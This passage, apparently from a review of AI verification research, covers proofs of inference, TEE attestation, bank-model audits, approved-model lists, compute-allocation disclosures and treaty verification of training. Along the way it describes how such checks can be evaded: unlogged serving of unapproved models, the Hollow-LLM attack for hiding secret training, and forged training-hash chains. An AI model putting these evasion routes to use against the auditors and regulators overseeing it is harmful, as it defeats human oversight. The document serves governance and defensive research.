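The paper's measurements show how slow proving can be, even for tiny models. A model with 110 parameters ran in 4.7 microseconds and took 594 milliseconds to prove, more than 100,000 times as long. Proving about one output in 1,000 reduced the average to 1.5 milliseconds per output. The paper describes this as a reduction of four orders of magnitude, but the figures give a factor of about 400. For a slightly larger model, the same sampling rate appeared to take less time than running the model without proofs. Each test run had only 300 outputs, so probably none were proved.

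Scaramuzza and colleagues use the term "deployment integrity gap" for the risk that the bank's live service runs a different model from the audited one. They suggest closing the gap by attesting the live service or keeping a hash chain over everything it serves. An auditor could also demand proofs for live replies, as long as the auditor chooses which ones.

### When the people affected must not see the model

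Bicakci's design for grant applications has to satisfy applicants as well as auditors. If applicants could study the model or the scoring rubric, they could tailor their proposals to it, but they still need some assurance that the agency used the rules it announced.

When the agency adopts its rules, it signs a list of hashes for the approved model, rubric, prompt template and software, and publishes the list in a transparency log. For each proposal, the TEE signs a bundle containing hashes of the original file, the cleaned text, the full model input and the output, plus the measurement and a timestamp from an outside service. Applicants can hash their own file and compare the result with the hash in the bundle. An appeal board can check that the approved configuration ran and that nobody changed the scores afterwards. A human panel makes the final decision.

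The agency shouldn't be the only keeper of the approved list, because it could then approve whatever it had run. Bicakci suggests giving the list to a regulator, a standards body or a group of organisations. The program that cleans the files runs outside the TEE, so the appeal board has to repeat that step to check that no paragraph is missing.

Sable can now prove a text of 16,384 tokens for 28 cents, although Bicakci rejected zero-knowledge proofs in April 2026 as far too expensive for models of this size. Sable's verifier has to see the whole prompt, including the secret rubric, so the proof would suit the appeal board but not the applicant. FlashProve hides the weights, but its limit of 1,024 tokens is too low for most proposals.

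### A regulator checking a bank's decisions

Regulators often need a fact about thousands of decisions. In the United States, the guidance SR 11-7 describes how banks should test and monitor their models. Banks usually comply by sending examiners documents, and sometimes model weights and customer records. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending proofs instead.

They sampled 32,768 of 409,905 real mortgage applications from 2022 and proved the model's statistical parity gap. A single sum over the whole sample would have produced numbers too large for the proof system, so they split the rows into 32 groups of 1,024 and proved each group separately. Each proof took under four seconds, and all 32 took about two minutes. The combined result was within 0.0029 of the true gap. A second set of proofs, which took about eight minutes in total, measured how closely the model's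 predicted probabilities matched real outcomes.

The researchers also found that placeholder codes in the data had distorted the fairness figure and made some proofs fail. They fixed this with a published set of cleaning rules. An examiner would also have to check such rules, because a bank could improve its score by choosing which records to clean.

These tests cover only two of the nine requirements that Uddin and colleagues drew up from the guidance. A fresh random number is supposed to determine which rows the bank must use, so that the bank can't pick favourable ones. In the experiment, the number was fixed and public, and the proofs don't yet show that the bank drew the sample correctly.

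Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that a TEE could run the same test faster and with less engineering, and they call the choice a policy decision. For a routine yearly examination, a TEE in an outside data centre seems to meet most needs. The examiner has more reason to ask for a proof if the bank runs its own machines.

### A regulator with a list of approved models

According to Razzaq, Anthropic names four uses for provable inference. AI companies could detect tampering with their own servers, and users could check where a text came from. Regulators could make sure that a provider serves only approved models. They could also confirm that hardware is serving inference, which would support rules on the pace of AI development.

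A regulator could enforce a list of approved models by publishing a commitment for each one, requiring a logged receipt for every reply, and demanding proofs for receipts picked at random. If model B isn't on the list, the provider can't produce a valid proof for B's replies. The regulator should include receipts for customers' requests as well as its own, because a provider might recognise the regulator's questions. Some customers' private conversations would then reach the regulator, unless a TEE did the checking.

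This method depends on the provider logging every reply, but a provider could serve an unapproved model to a favoured customer on separate machines without creating a receipt.

### Computation that nobody declares

Proving every declared reply does not reveal undeclared computation. Suppose a company owns 100,000 GPUs and proves every reply that 60,000 of them produce. All the proofs are valid, but the other 40,000 GPUs could be idle, serving an unapproved model or training a new one.

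This matters most for pacing, which Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, defines as acting to delay when AI reaches a given level of capability. Lifland wants companies to report how much of their computing power goes to AI research, safety research and outside customers, and wants independent auditors to verify the reports. Under a 10% cap on research, for example, the company with 100,000 GPUs could use 10,000 for research. The auditors would have to check that the other 90,000 do what the company claims and that the company has no hidden GPUs. Lifland argues that nearly all pacing proposals need both checks, even those that only require safeguards, because a company could switch off the safeguards on hidden GPUs.

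Proofs of inference can help an auditor check the declared machines. The auditor could multiply the number of proved tokens by the GPU time each should take, then compare the total with the time the company reports. But a company could defeat this check with the Hollow-LLM attack that Song describes. It could prove every reply from a hollow model, report the GPU time a full model would need, and use the difference for secret training. Song's design also hides the architecture, so an auditor couldn't calculate the expected work from the model's size.

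Even an accurate count of inference doesn't show what people use it for. Lifland points out that a model sold to outside customers could do AI research whose results get back to the company that sold it. An auditor would need to know who the customers are as well as which model served them.

Electricity use could provide a separate check, since data centres already have power meters. However, Ansari found no provider that reports energy use per request and rated this kind of monitoring speculative.

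### States that don't control the hardware

A state that checks a rival's compliance can't rely much on attestation, because the rival can open its own machines and may have the skill to forge reports. Ansari tested all twenty mechanisms against adversaries in four roles and at three levels of capability. None was adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Proofs of inference were inadequate in every case where they applied, which is puzzling because more money doesn't make a false statement easier to prove. This result may reflect the lack of a working product at the time.

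*Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) compares two ways to verify an agreement between states. Inference-only verification would check that monitored chips do nothing except run permitted models, which could support a complete pause on training. States could check this with proofs or by re-running random samples, but would still need a way to account for undeclared computation. Training verification would check that each training run stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum amount of computation. It is probably harder to build, but would allow some training to continue. Lui warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference-only verification.

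Neither approach is ready. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that a treaty to pause training today would mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let the data centres reopen. David isn't an expert and says so, but the conclusion fits Ansari's ratings.

### Proving how a model was trained

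In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a way to verify training without revealing the model or its data. It works in four steps:

- Before training, the company publishes a single hash that covers the architecture, the dataset and the initial weights.
- During training, the GPUs hash some of the intermediate numbers in every layer at every step. The company publishes these hashes in a chain. Devices called network taps, which the auditor installs, separately hash the data that passes between servers.
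- Once the chain is fixed, the auditor chooses a step at random.
- The company reloads the weights from that step, runs it again, and proves that randomly chosen parts of the calculation match both the published hashes and the traffic that the taps recorded.

The proof checks the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs performed, so it doesn't need an integer surrogate. It also covers only samples, which keeps the cost down. The company does have to store the weights from recent steps. For a model with 405 billion parameters at two bytes each, 100 steps take

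405 billion × 2 bytes × 100 = 81 terabytes

which is modest for a company that trains such models.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Most of the added cost comes from making the GPUs produce exactly the same numbers when they repeat a step. The estimate excludes the cost of generating the proofs and relies on measurements from a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. Some common ways of splitting a larger model would cost more until someone writes new software for them.

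The team thinks a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. They list thirteen open problems. A central one is working out exactly how each block of numbers turns into network traffic, which the auditor must know to compare the company's calculation with what the taps recorded. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or traffic between GPUs in the same server. The team says these could be added without a new design. But many leading models already use mixture-of-experts layers and reinforcement learning, so a system that arrived in 36 months without them would miss much of the training that states want to limit.

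*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a working prototype with a narrower purpose, which is to certify the outcome of a language model's training. The same method can support audits of fairness and safety. The benchmarks used synthetic numbers instead of real training data. A rival state also couldn't use a certificate about the finished model to determine how much computation went into it.

The company produces all the other evidence itself, so without the network taps it could invent a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never happened and use the GPUs for something else. But the taps cover only the data centres where the auditor has installed them. States would still need chip sales records, satellite images, inspectors or informants to find a data centre that the rival never declared.
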